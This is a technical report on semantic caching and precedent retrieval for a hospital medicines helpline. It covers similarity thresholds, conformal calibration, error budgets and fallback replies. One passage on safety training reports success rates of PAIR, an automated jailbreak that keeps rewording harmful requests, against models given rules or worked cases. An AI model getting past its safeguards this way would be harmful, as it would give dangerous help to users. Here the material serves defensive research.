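| 0.45 | 68.3% | 17.8% | 44.0 |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 43.9 |
| 0.75 | 55.2% | 12.0% | 41.9 |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 34.8 |

The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong. τ should therefore be about 0.5 if the predictors are accurate. The best measured values of τ were 0.40 and 0.45, and 0.50 scored only 0.1 points lower.

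A heavier penalty for wrong answers raises the best threshold considerably. If each wrong answer lost ten points, the score at τ = 0.05 would be about −166, and of the thresholds Zhu and colleagues tried, only 0.95 would score clearly above zero, at about 6. Even at the strictest setting, one answer in 13 was wrong, which is far too many for the medicines line. An operator with a limit of 0.2% wrong answers would need to apply the threshold to a better similarity score.

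The curve makes it easier to compare systems fairly. Zhu and colleagues also tried prompting the model to weigh the document's reliability and say "I don't know" if it couldn't answer accurately. The model answered 59.8% of the questions and got 28.8% of those wrong. At nearly the same coverage, 60.8%, SABER got 14.3% wrong. An operator can also adjust SABER's threshold, whereas a prompt gives a single point on the graph.

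Some scores produce an almost flat curve. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested question answering with misleading additions to the questions, such as a false premise. With an ordinary model that rates documents by their relevance to the question, dropping the lowest-rated questions barely improved accuracy. Their own system rates how well a document would support the right answer despite the misleading additions. Its accuracy was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it dropped the lowest-rated fifth and 78.0% when it dropped half. If the hospital's similarity scores behaved like the ordinary model's ratings, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and add almost no safety. The hospital should therefore draw the curve before discussing where to set the threshold.

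There is also a limit to how good a curve can be. Suppose a share μ of all answers would be wrong, and the operator accepts a share α of wrong answers among those given. Even a perfect score must then turn away at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the requests, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). For the 700 matches above 0.80, μ is 6%, so with α = 0 a perfect score would turn away only the 42 wrong matches. The hospital's similarity score turns away 450 matches to remove the same 42.

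### Conformal calibration

*Conformal risk control* chooses a threshold and provides a guarantee from the same data, without the selection problem described above. Each request counts as 1 if it receives a wrong stored answer and as 0 otherwise, including when it goes to the fallback. With $n$ test requests, of which $k(\lambda)$ receive a wrong answer at threshold $\lambda$, the operator takes the lowest threshold for which

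$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next request being an error. The probability that the next request receives a wrong stored answer is then at most α. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, this guarantee holds for finite samples and assumes nothing about the data's distribution except *exchangeability*, which means that the test requests and the next request were equally likely to arrive in any order.

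In the hospital's test, the formula gives 43/1,001 = 4.3% for a threshold of 0.80, 1.0% for 0.88 and 0.1% for 0.94. At 0.94, 750 of the 1,000 requests go to the fallback. Among the quarter of patients who receive a stored answer, the rate is 0.4%, twice the 0.2% limit for high-risk requests. The 0.1% figure is below that limit only because it is a share of all requests, including those sent to the fallback.

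The simple formula can't directly control the error rate among answered requests because it works only for quantities that never rise when the threshold does. Raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers, but it may increase the share of matches that are wrong, as Zou and colleagues' test of GPTCache showed.

The guarantee is also an average over all the test sets the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky draw can lead to a threshold that is too loose. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a version that limits this risk with the Clopper-Pearson bound, which extends the calculation for zero errors to any number of errors. With nine errors in 480 matches above 0.88, the observed error rate is 1.9% and the 95% upper bound is 3.2%.

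Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet. Requests change when a new medicine comes into use or flu season starts, and they may become less similar to the test set each month. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that a threshold calibrated on one data set and used on another missed its target in 14 of 16 cases.

A change in the mix of requests can push a group's error rate over the limit. The hierarchical method's developers calibrated a single threshold for all groups of questions, then moderately changed each group's share. In 47% of resampled trials, at least one group exceeded the limit. A single threshold controls only the average error rate, so a hard group can have a much higher rate while easy questions keep the average low. The hospital should therefore calibrate each risk level separately, even though this leaves much less data for the high-risk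 one.

### A threshold for every precedent

Setting one threshold per risk level still applies the same cutoff to every precedent at that level. Singh and colleagues write that the scores of valid and false matches overlap so heavily that a single cutoff either exceeds the error budget or stops being useful. vCache, the semantic cache by Schroeder and colleagues, therefore learns a separate rule for each stored question.

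It learns from the questions it doesn't answer from the cache. A language model writes a new answer to each of these, and comparing that answer with the stored one shows whether the stored answer would have been correct. vCache fits a curve to these labels,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s-\theta)}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, θ the score at which the stored answer is correct half the time and γ the steepness of the curve. Since a curve based on a few labels is uncertain, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate $r(s)$ of the probability that the stored answer is wrong. If $r(s)$ is no higher than the error budget δ, it always sends the answer. Otherwise it sends the answer with probability $\delta/r(s)$ and calls the language model the rest of the time.

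If the error budget is 1% and a stored answer has an estimated 4% chance of being wrong, vCache sends it in a quarter of cases. The chance of sending a wrong stored answer is then 0.25 × 0.04 = 1%, which meets the budget. This holds if the curve has the right shape and the questions are independent and come from the same distribution. Schroeder and colleagues report up to 12.5 times as many cache hits as older methods, and error rates up to 26 times lower.

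However, this guarantee protects a patient less than it seems to, because anyone who receives the stored answer faces a 4% chance that it is wrong. The average is 1% only because of the random draw. Under the cost rule with a limit of 1%, nobody should receive that answer. Two patients with the same question could also get different treatment by chance. Random draws make sense in a cache, which has to keep collecting labels and can get a new answer in a few seconds, but the medicines line should not use them.

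### A pooled budget with audits

A separate rule for each entry leaves much of the error budget unused. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that vCache used only 12 to 55% of its budget on three public collections of questions. vCache never sends a stored answer from an entry with fewer than four labels, and with an error budget of 1%, 33 to 64% of its decisions involved such an entry.

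Their own system, Surplus, pools the budget over all questions:

1. It groups confirmed rewordings of a question, so that a new wording can use the labels of the others.
2. It gives each incoming question a risk score and sorts it into one of 48 bins.
3. It opens the bins in order of risk, starting with the lowest, as long as a cautious estimate of the overall error rate stays below 75% of the budget. It answers questions in open bins from the cache.
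4. It audits a random 20% of the questions in open bins by calling the language model instead and checking whether the stored answer would have been correct.
5. It keeps a ledger of estimated errors and closes bins if they run ahead of the budget.

Suppose Surplus has handled 10,000 questions with an error budget of 1%. Its target is 75% of that budget, or 75 wrong answers. Audits found 20 questions for which the stored answer would have been wrong. Surplus serves stored answers to four questions for every one it audits, so it has probably sent about 80 wrong answers, five more than planned. With the published settings, the ledger then lowers the target error rate from 0.75% to about 0.42% until errors are back to the planned level.

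The audit estimate is correct on average whatever order the questions arrive in. Unlike conformal calibration, it doesn't require future questions to resemble past ones, because the random audits always come from current traffic. But Surplus can react only after errors have occurred, and for every error an audit finds, the cache has on average already sent four wrong answers.

### How well the budgets held

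Cui and colleagues tested the methods on five streams of questions with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for 15 combinations in all. Three streams (chat prompts, classification prompts and web searches) were in random order. The other two changed over time, one because it was sorted by class and the other because it combined several data sets. A method counted as holding a budget for a stream only if it stayed within that budget in every run.

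| Method | Budget held | Worst error rate, as a multiple of the budget | Chat prompts answered from the cache (1% budget) | Web searches answered from the cache (1% budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 | 65.6% | 23.2% |
| Fixed threshold, 0.98 | 9 of 15 | 8.0 | 51.5% | 17.0% |
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 10 of 15 | 5.2 | 32.3% | 8.6% |
| Best threshold on validation data | 0 of 9 | 2.7 | 13.5% | 17.0% |
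| Conformal, calibrated once | 12 of 15 | 18.0 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| vCache | 14 of 15 | 1.4 | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Surplus | 15 of 15 | 0.84 | 25.5% | 6.9% |

All three fixed thresholds exceeded the 1% budget on both the chat prompts and the web searches. On the stream that combined several data sets, they matched at most 0.3% of questions. A threshold can therefore be much too loose for one service and match almost nothing on another, so an operator shouldn't copy 0.97 from someone else's system.

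The threshold that did best on validation data exceeded the budget in all nine combinations where Cui and colleagues could test it. All nine used questions in random order, so the kind of questions hadn't changed since validation. A selection effect is probably part of the reason, because the method picks the threshold with the most hits that just fits the budget on the validation data. The cache also grows as it runs, and each new entry could cause a false match. A hospital that adds precedents after calibrating would have the same problem.

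The conformal method calibrated its threshold on the first 10% of each stream and then froze it. On the sorted stream with an error budget of 1%, its final error rate was 11 to 13 times the budget, because later questions belonged to different classes from the calibration questions. vCache failed in only one combination of stream and budget, the sorted stream at 2%.

Keeping to the budget greatly reduced coverage. With a 1% budget, Surplus answered 6.9% of the web searches from the cache and sent the rest to the language model, while the fixed threshold of 0.97 answered 23.2% from the cache. No cache could have answered all of them, since 30% of the searches had no rewording anywhere in the stream. Sending a request to the model delays a search service by only a few seconds, but on the medicines line those requests might go to a pharmacist.

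The developers ran these tests themselves, though some of their checks support the result. When they removed both the ledger and the labels from ordinary calls to the language model, Surplus's worst error rate on the sorted stream was 1.2 times the budget. With either safeguard alone, it stayed within the budget.

### Why the guarantees don't transfer to high-risk requests

The budgets in these tests limit disagreement with a chosen set of labels, and the labels may be wrong. When such a cache is running, it takes its labels from a language model's live answers. The tests of *MVR-cache* (2026), a variant of vCache, treated GPT-4o-mini's response to each prompt as the correct answer. If a model gives bad advice about a double dose, a stored answer with the same bad advice counts as correct. Live answers can be a poor standard even for factual questions. *Many Steps into One* reports that the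 accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 63% on questions requiring two steps of reasoning to 19% on those requiring four.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a budget is only as strict as its labels, and that human reviewers applied a stricter standard to the web searches than the benchmark's. The choice of judge also affects how often the cache can be used. When they replaced Qwen3-8B with a larger model as the judge on the same chat prompts, both vCache and Surplus answered only about half as many questions from the cache.

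The budgets also average errors over all requests, including those the cache did not answer. With a 1% budget on web searches, vCache answered 3.5% of searches and Surplus answered 6.9%. Wrong answers made up 0.41% of all searches for vCache and 0.66% for Surplus, both within the budget, but about 12% of the answers vCache gave and 10% of those Surplus gave were wrong. For high-risk requests, the hospital should set its limit on the error rate among patients who receive a stored answer.

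Pooling across risk levels creates another problem. If thousands of correct answers about opening hours leave part of the budget unused, a pooled system could use it to accept doubtful matches about children's doses. Cui and colleagues treat an unused budget as waste, which is reasonable for a cache meant to save computing time, but on the medicines line an unused high-risk budget means fewer patients got wrong advice.

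The hospital could replace the model's labels with those of its pharmacists, but it would have very few of them. *Many Steps into One* gives a formula for how many checked uses it takes to trust a single stored answer. Let $r_1$ be the reliability of a good answer, $r_0$ that of a bad one and δ the accepted risk of trusting a bad one. The number is about

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{r_1\ln\frac{r_1}{r_0}+(1-r_1)\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}}.$$

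The pharmacists would have to check about 185 uses to tell a precedent that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time, with δ = 5%. If patients ask the question once a week, that takes three and a half years, and the count starts over whenever the guidance changes. According to the paper, popular problems are suitable for reuse, but rare ones change before anyone can check enough uses to trust them.

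Most high-risk precedents on the medicines line will be rare. The hospital could calibrate its low-risk threshold within days and its medium-risk threshold once it has a few hundred checked matches. For high-risk requests, it would be safer to keep the threshold at 0.97 and have a pharmacist confirm each match before the patient sees the answer. Checking a match takes less time than writing a new reply, and each confirmation adds a label for the hospital's next review of the threshold.

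## Letting close precedents guide a new decision

Some requests lie near several precedents without matching any of them, such as the one from the patient who asks whether a neighbour may collect her prescription. Suppose the store holds decisions on three similar requests: a husband may collect, a paid carer may collect, and a 14-year-old son may not. All three score above the threshold, but the field check blocks each one because the person collecting is different. The hospital could treat this as a failed match, or it could give a language model the three precedents and the written rule that staff hand medicines only to adults whom the patient has named, and let the model decide.

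The precedents are only worth including if the model decides better with them than with the rule alone.

### Where precedents beat written rules

The most direct evidence in favour comes from online communities. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines. In three Reddit communities the task was to keep or remove a comment. Two other groups rated how toxic a social media post was, from 1 to 5. The case-based procedure has three steps:

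1. A search finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are nearest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the new decision. If there is a tie, the nearest case on either side of it settles the matter.

This resembles the vote among neighbours, except that someone first removes the cases that don't apply, and the remaining votes count equally. Compared with written guidelines, accuracy rose by the following number of percentage points:

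| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets of them | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The model was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, from the winter of 2023–24, and current models may apply written guidelines much better. It was also called separately for each of the 15 cases but only once for the guidelines. The human samples were small, and the coronavirus figure is based on a single batch of ten comments.

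"Accurate" here means agreeing with the moderators' actual decisions or with the group's average rating, so past decisions are good evidence of it. If moderators tolerate a kind of joke that their rules seem to forbid, only their past decisions will show it. On the medicines line, however, a decision can be consistent with every earlier one and still harm the patient.

The vote in step 3 also mattered. After reviewing the cases, the human participants made their own decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had selected. These free decisions were significantly better than rule-based ones in only one of the five groups, AmItheAsshole, where the vote had made no significant difference. In the other four, reading similar cases did not measurably help by itself. Chen and Zhang couldn't test free decisions with the language model because the cases didn't fit into a single prompt.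 They also never gave anyone rules and cases together, which is what the hospital would do.

A hospital should not copy the procedure's default of following the nearest retrieved case even when none applies. Under that default, the case of the man who took two tablets would be decided by the missed-dose precedent.

### Changing a classifier by editing its examples

A model can also use precedents as evidence without following a vote among them. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a safety classifier from Meta. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8b, to classify a prompt after reading the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. An operator can change the classifier's behaviour by editing the library of examples, which takes minutes to hours, whereas retraining takes days to weeks.

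They tested this on image prompts unlike the training data, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.229 with the original library. Adding 1,691 examples, mostly from the same kind of data as the test, raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. On a harder version of the test, which included misspelled and otherwise disguised prompts, the average score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with the first 212 added examples and to 0.677 with all of them.

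Chen and colleagues then reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The classifier switched its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones, a difference they attribute to Llama 3's earlier safety training. An operator can make such a classifier stricter by adding a forbidden example, but can't rely on an approved example to make it more permissive. Similarly, a harmless request wrongly stored as forbidden will probably make the classifier block others like it, while the opposite mistake is less likely to change its verdicts.

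A model can also use precedents to decide which rule to apply. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, built a filter that checks images against 11 policies, on subjects such as violence, deception and spam. Each precedent consists of an image, the policy, the verdict, and a caption and reason written by a model. If the model reaches the wrong verdict, it criticises and revises its caption, then tries again. The precedent enters the database only if the new verdict is right.

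The researchers used only 16 labelled images per policy. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.584 with all 11 policies in the prompt to 0.726 with retrieved precedents instead, and Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 0.569 to 0.691. Both models date from 2024. GPT-4o improved most on health (0.273 to 0.743) and became slightly worse on sexual content (0.787 to 0.768). A retrieved precedent includes its policy, so part of the gain may come from leaving ten irrelevant policies out of the prompt. The hospital could get that part by retrieving the right rule without any precedents.

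### Teaching a model to reason from cases

Two lines of work presented at ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, include cases in a model's training. The first builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason over detailed safety rules before they answer. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with a short general principle with worked cases attached.

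They began by putting the rules or the cases in the prompt, without any training. In all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of test, harmful requests succeeded less often with cases than with detailed rules. But cases didn't always beat having no instructions at all. PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request, succeeded this often:

| Model | No instructions | Detailed rules | Short principle and cases |
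|---|---|---|---|
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

Only Deepthought, which is trained to reason step by step, became harder to trick. The attack succeeded more often against the two Llama models when they had extra material to reason about. Training helped more. After Llama-3-8B was trained on 500 examples of case-based reasoning, PAIR succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% after training on rule-based reasoning. Jin and colleagues then developed CADA, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning, and they report that it reduces both harmful answers and false refusals.

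These cases illustrate types of harm, and Jin and colleagues didn't select them for their closeness to a particular request. The results therefore support adding worked examples to a rule, but they provide little evidence about using cases close to the request.

The other line of work teaches models to moderate content by analogy. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) retrieved similar cases for each training example and had a model write out a comparison with them. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained on these comparisons. Its average F1 score on Chinese posts rose from 64.3 to 89.2, while Class-RAG scored 75.5 in the same test. However, ordinary training on the same posts without comparisons reached 84.2, so reasoning by analogy accounts for only about five of the 25 points gained.

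Once trained, CARO generates its own cases for comparison instead of retrieving them. Nobody has approved these cases, so CARO is unsuitable for a precedent policy. Its developers also warn that some of its analogies may be misleading.

The approach in *CHAIRO* (Lu, Mou and Wu, 2026) would be easier to supervise. One model finds similar cases, another derives an explicit rule from them, and the moderating model learns to use such rules. The researchers report better accuracy than with static retrieval. On the medicines line, the precedents about the husband, the carer and the son might yield the rule "any adult may collect". A pharmacist could see at once that the rule is too broad, because it doesn't require the patient's consent.

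### Separating the recorded decision from the facts

Most of these tests changed whole precedents. The Class-RAG test reversed the labels but left the facts of the examples unchanged, so it couldn't compare the influence of labels and facts. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately, using models current in October 2026.

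In one of their examples, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had since removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. Steam guarantees refunds within 14 days and under two hours of play, and decides other requests at its discretion. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the policy, the request and three past cases nearly identical to the request. The model approved the refund in all six tries when the three cases were marked APPROVE, but in none of six when they were marked DENY and none of six when no decisions were recorded.

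For the main experiment, one of the researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests without help from a model. DeepSeek decided each request four times without precedents. The test set consisted of the 65 borderline requests, which DeepSeek approved in 25 to 75% of those tries.

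Each request got six close variants, which changed one to five of its facts. Three were cases that the policy would approve and three were cases that it would deny. The model saw one of these sets of three, with APPROVE on every case, DENY on every case or no decision at all. In some conditions the recorded decision was therefore wrong for the facts. The instructions always told the model to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the new request. With six tries per request, DeepSeek approved the following shares:

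| Decisions recorded on the three precedents | Facts that support approval | Facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without precedents, it approved 55.1%.

The effect of the recorded decisions is the difference between the APPROVE and DENY rows, averaged over the two columns:

$$L=\frac{(44.1-5.6)+(73.6-28.7)}{2}=41.7\text{ points}$$

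The effect of the facts is the difference between the columns in the row without decisions:

$$F=33.1-59.2\approx-26\text{ points}$$

The negative sign is the surprising part. Seeing three cases that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna and found the same pattern (95% intervals in brackets):

| Change in the precedents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
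|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE | +41.7 points (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 points (22.2 to 41.9) |
| Facts from supporting denial to supporting approval | −26.2 points (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 points (−35.4 to −9.5) |

The recorded decisions also had a large effect under six invented policies that no model could have seen in training. The effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In a paired comparison, letting DeepSeek think before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Part of that reduction may be because DeepSeek approves far fewer requests overall when it thinks.

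Even a store with no mistakes can push a decision the wrong way, because correct precedents didn't simply steer the model towards their own outcome. When the precedents deserved approval and were recorded as APPROVE, the approval rate was 44.1%, 11 points lower than with no precedents.

### Why supporting facts can lower approval

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the precedents to work out what the new request lacks; for example, three hours of play stands out next to three games played for under two hours. Or good cases may raise the model's standard, whatever the new request lacks. The experiment can't separate the two. On the medicines line, a neighbour might look unsuitable next to three relatives who live with the patient, even though the rule only requires an adult the patient has named.

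If the effect reflected a real weakness, it would be a useful correction and should appear mainly in requests that deserve denial. To check this, three people judged 40 of the 65 requests using only the written policy, then agreed on an answer for each. They reached a clear verdict on 39. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points for the 19 requests the reviewers would have approved and by 23.3 points for the 20 they would have denied. In the first group, this moved the model away from the human answer. With so few requests, the difference between the groups could be as large as about 25 points in either direction, so the facts may still work partly as a correction.

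The effect of the recorded decisions depended on how close the precedents were. In a further run with DeepSeek, each request was also paired with the precedents of another request under the same policy:

| Change in the precedents | Near-copies of the request | Another request's precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE | +42.7 points | +9.0 points |
| Facts from supporting denial to supporting approval | −29.0 points | −22.3 points |

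The result for the recorded decisions of another request's precedents was uncertain, with an interval from 0.0 to 16.5 points, but the drop from 42.7 points was clear. This complicates a precedent policy, because a higher similarity threshold selects the precedents whose recorded decisions influence the model most. That influence helps if the decision also applies to the new request, but if one decisive fact differs, the model is more likely to copy the wrong outcome.

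Precedents had less effect on requests that weren't borderline. Yao and colleagues paired 72 cases from outside the test set with another request's precedents. DeepSeek had always approved or always denied most of these cases. Switching the decisions recorded in the precedents changed the approval rate by 4.0 points, which narrowly missed significance. The researchers didn't test clear cases with precedents that nearly copied the request, so the effect could be larger with such precedents.

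The experiment has other limits. The researchers constructed the precedents, and a real search would return a more varied set, often with both outcomes in it. Each decision was a single call about a short fact sheet. The researchers relied on DeepSeek to select borderline requests, many of which were not borderline for Luna. Refunds and warranty claims also differ from medicines, although the neighbour's request likewise involves a written rule, a few facts and a yes or no.

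### Re-deciding the stored cases

If recorded decisions have this much influence, a wrong one in the store can lead to wrong decisions on new requests. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model decide every retrieved case again from its facts alone, and showing the new verdict instead of the stored one.

They built a store of 468 cases under the invented policies and reversed some of the recorded decisions. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search found three cases, which either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 then checked. In the full version, the model checked each case in a separate call. In a cheaper version, it screened all three together and checked a case separately only if its answer was uncertain or the case ranked high in the search.

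The researchers decided in advance that the check should remove at least 70% of the shift in new decisions caused by reversing a quarter of the recorded decisions at random. The check missed that goal, as its four versions removed an estimated 31 to 50%, and even those figures could be due to chance.

That measure also counted mistakes by the checking model. In an additional analysis, Yao and colleagues measured only how far new decisions moved in the direction of the reversed ones. They also counted correct answers on 44 clear cases. With a quarter of the store wrong, the results were:

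| What the deciding model saw | Shift, errors at random | Shift, errors in the highest-ranked cases | Clear cases correct, errors at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 points | 40.2 points | 94.7% |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work them out again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| Facts without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| Re-decided cases (range of four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 94.7 to 97.0% |
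| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

The last row isn't zero, probably because correct decisions influence the model too, and removing them moves its answers in the same direction as reversing them. Measured this way, re-deciding removed most of the damage. Telling the model to work out the past decisions again did almost nothing when the errors were in the cases the search ranked highest. Taking a majority of four answers didn't help either, since all four relied on the same wrong precedents.

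DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the correct decisions in this store, which may have given it an advantage as a checker. Another drawback of re-deciding on the medicines line is that it would replace a pharmacist's decision with a model's. The hospital could run the same check but keep the pharmacist's decision. If the model's verdict differs, the entry may be out of date or the model may be wrong, and a pharmacist can find out which.

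### When to let precedents guide the model

A close precedent doesn't automatically make a generated decision safer. This is compatible with the gains Chen and Zhang found, because their tests used the community's past decisions as the standard of correctness, so following them was the aim. Under a written policy, the facts of the new request should determine the decision, and the recorded outcome of a similar case can pull the model away from those facts.

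Precedents can still help a model apply a rule. On the 44 clear cases, accuracy was higher with precedents than without, even when a quarter of the recorded decisions were wrong. In another test, with 24 cases that needed one step of arithmetic, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents and 93.8% with correct ones. Both tests are small, but they suggest precedents are most useful where the rule gives a definite answer. A hospital might most want guidance from earlier decisions on borderline requests, but the outcome of those requests depends heavily on which precedents the search finds.

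The hospital could look for such requests by having the model decide each one twice, once with the rule alone and once with the precedents added. If both decisions allow the neighbour to collect the tablets, the system sends the answer. If they differ, a pharmacist decides. Some disagreements would be due to chance. When Yao and colleagues repeated the same call, DeepSeek's decisions on borderline requests differed 14.7% of the time. A request that gets different decisions from identical calls is still a good one to give to a pharmacist. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, because the model may misread the rule both times.

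Before using guided decisions, the hospital should repeat the experiment on its own past requests, with the recorded decisions intact, reversed and removed. If reversing them changes many outcomes, the model is copying precedents more than applying the rule. Even if the results are good, the hospital should limit automatic guided decisions to low-risk requests, such as who may collect a prescription. For a medium-risk question about a missed dose, the model could draft a reply for a pharmacist to approve. For a double dose, the pharmacist should read the patient's message before seeing any draft, because a fluent draft based on a similar case might influence her too.

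## What the system does when nothing matches

A request can lack a usable precedent for several reasons, and the best fallback depends on the reason. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore that answers questions about cataract surgery from documents the hospital's staff selected. If the documents contain no answer, the chatbot sends a templated "I don't know" reply.

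*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of the chatbot's use, during which 318 patients and companions sent 1,992 messages. The chatbot sent its fallback template in reply to 9% of medical questions and 23% of practical ones, such as when to arrive. About 38% of these replies were due to gaps in the documents, 29% to questions about a particular patient, whose records the chatbot couldn't see, and 22% to unclear or incomplete questions.

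Adding documents would fix only the gaps. A question about one patient's surgery needs a member of staff or access to the records, and an unclear question needs a question in return. On the medicines line, the risk level limits the choice further:

| Fallback | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Yes | Yes, if a condition is unknown | Only while the system is already calling a pharmacist | The system assumes the answer, or the patient gives up |
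| Offer the nearest approved questions | Yes | Yes, with their conditions shown | No | The patient picks one that doesn't fit |
| Send a template | Yes, with a link or phone number | Yes, with the pharmacy's number and hours | Yes, immediately, with the emergency number | The patient takes it as reassurance or gets stuck |
| Let a model give general information | Yes | Only from approved leaflets, without instructions | No | The patient treats it as personal advice |
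| Use a restricted model | Yes | Only to draft a reply for a pharmacist | No | The restriction doesn't address the risk |
| Call a person | Rarely | Yes, if nothing above helps | Always | Nobody replies in time |
| Refuse | If the request is outside the service | If the request is outside the service | Never without also calling a person | The patient looks for an answer elsewhere |

### Asking the patient a question

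A clarifying question adds one message and a few seconds to the conversation. It works best when a precedent fits except for one unknown condition. The woman who missed a tablet can easily answer "Which tablet did you forget?", but she would have to guess which details to give if the system only said "Please give more details."

The wording also matters because a question can reveal which reply will get an answer. If the system asks, "Did you miss just one dose, today?", a patient in a hurry may simply say yes, so it is safer to ask, "When should you have taken it?"

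A language model may also fill in the missing fact itself instead of asking for it. Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, built a chatbot for clinicians that asks for missing values and passes them to tested calculation software. In simulated conversations written in full sentences, it never returned a wrong result. But in 2% of queries it assumed a required value without asking, and in 2% it stopped asking after the user had supplied only some of the values. When the conversations used medical shorthand, 2.4% of the results were wrong because the model had given the software wrong inputs.

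The chatbot used GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The medicines line can prevent this mistake if ordinary code, rather than the model, blocks stored answers while a required field is empty.

The system also has to connect the reply with the original question. CataractBot couldn't do this. When a patient sent an identification number that staff had asked for, the chatbot treated it as a new message and answered "I don't know" again. The medicines line should keep the first question open and rerun the whole check when the reply arrives. If one or two follow-up questions don't resolve the original question, it should move to another fallback.

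### Offering the nearest approved questions

The system can show the patient three or four stored questions and let her choose. This helps when she has worded an ordinary question unusually, and she has to do little more than read the list.

The system should suggest only questions that it can answer. CataractBot suggests three related questions after each reply, but a language model writes them without checking the documents. In the pilot study by Ramjee and colleagues, eight of the suggestions that people tapped led to "I don't know". In the longer deployment, people who couldn't find out when their surgery was due often kept tapping suggestions, sometimes the same one several times. One companion tapped nine times after asking when to come to the hospital.

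The medicines line would take its suggestions from the store, so each would have an answer. But the patient would then do the matching without knowing the conditions. A man who has taken two tablets might choose "I forgot my ramipril this morning" because it is the only option that mentions his medicine. Each suggestion should state its main conditions, for instance "I forgot one ramipril tablet today (adults only)". After the patient chooses, the system should still check the patient's own message against those conditions. The list should always include "None of these", which leads to the pharmacy.

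### What a good template contains

A template takes almost no effort to send, but every sentence in it has to be safe for everyone who might receive it. The sentence "This can probably wait until Monday" would suit most unanswered questions, but it could seriously harm a few patients.

MARVIN, a Canadian chatbot for people with HIV, selects from answers that a medical team has approved. If it still can't interpret a question after two attempts, it gives a fixed reply, according to *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2024). The reply begins, "I'm sorry, I can't understand your question right now," and then tells the user to contact a healthcare professional "if you need to".

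This message says what the chatbot can't do and suggests a next step, but gives no name or phone number. "Right now" could encourage the patient to try again later, and "if you need to" leaves the patient to judge whether the matter is serious, which may be what they were asking.

A template for medium-risk questions on the medicines line could read:

> This service can't answer your question, but a pharmacist can. To speak to one, phone the number below between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., or press "Call me back". If you have taken too much medicine or feel seriously unwell, phone the emergency number now.

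The first sentence states the limit without suggesting that the patient wrote badly. The second gives a next step, a contact and the hours. Even the medium-risk template needs the emergency sentence, because the risk check will sometimes rate a double dose as medium.

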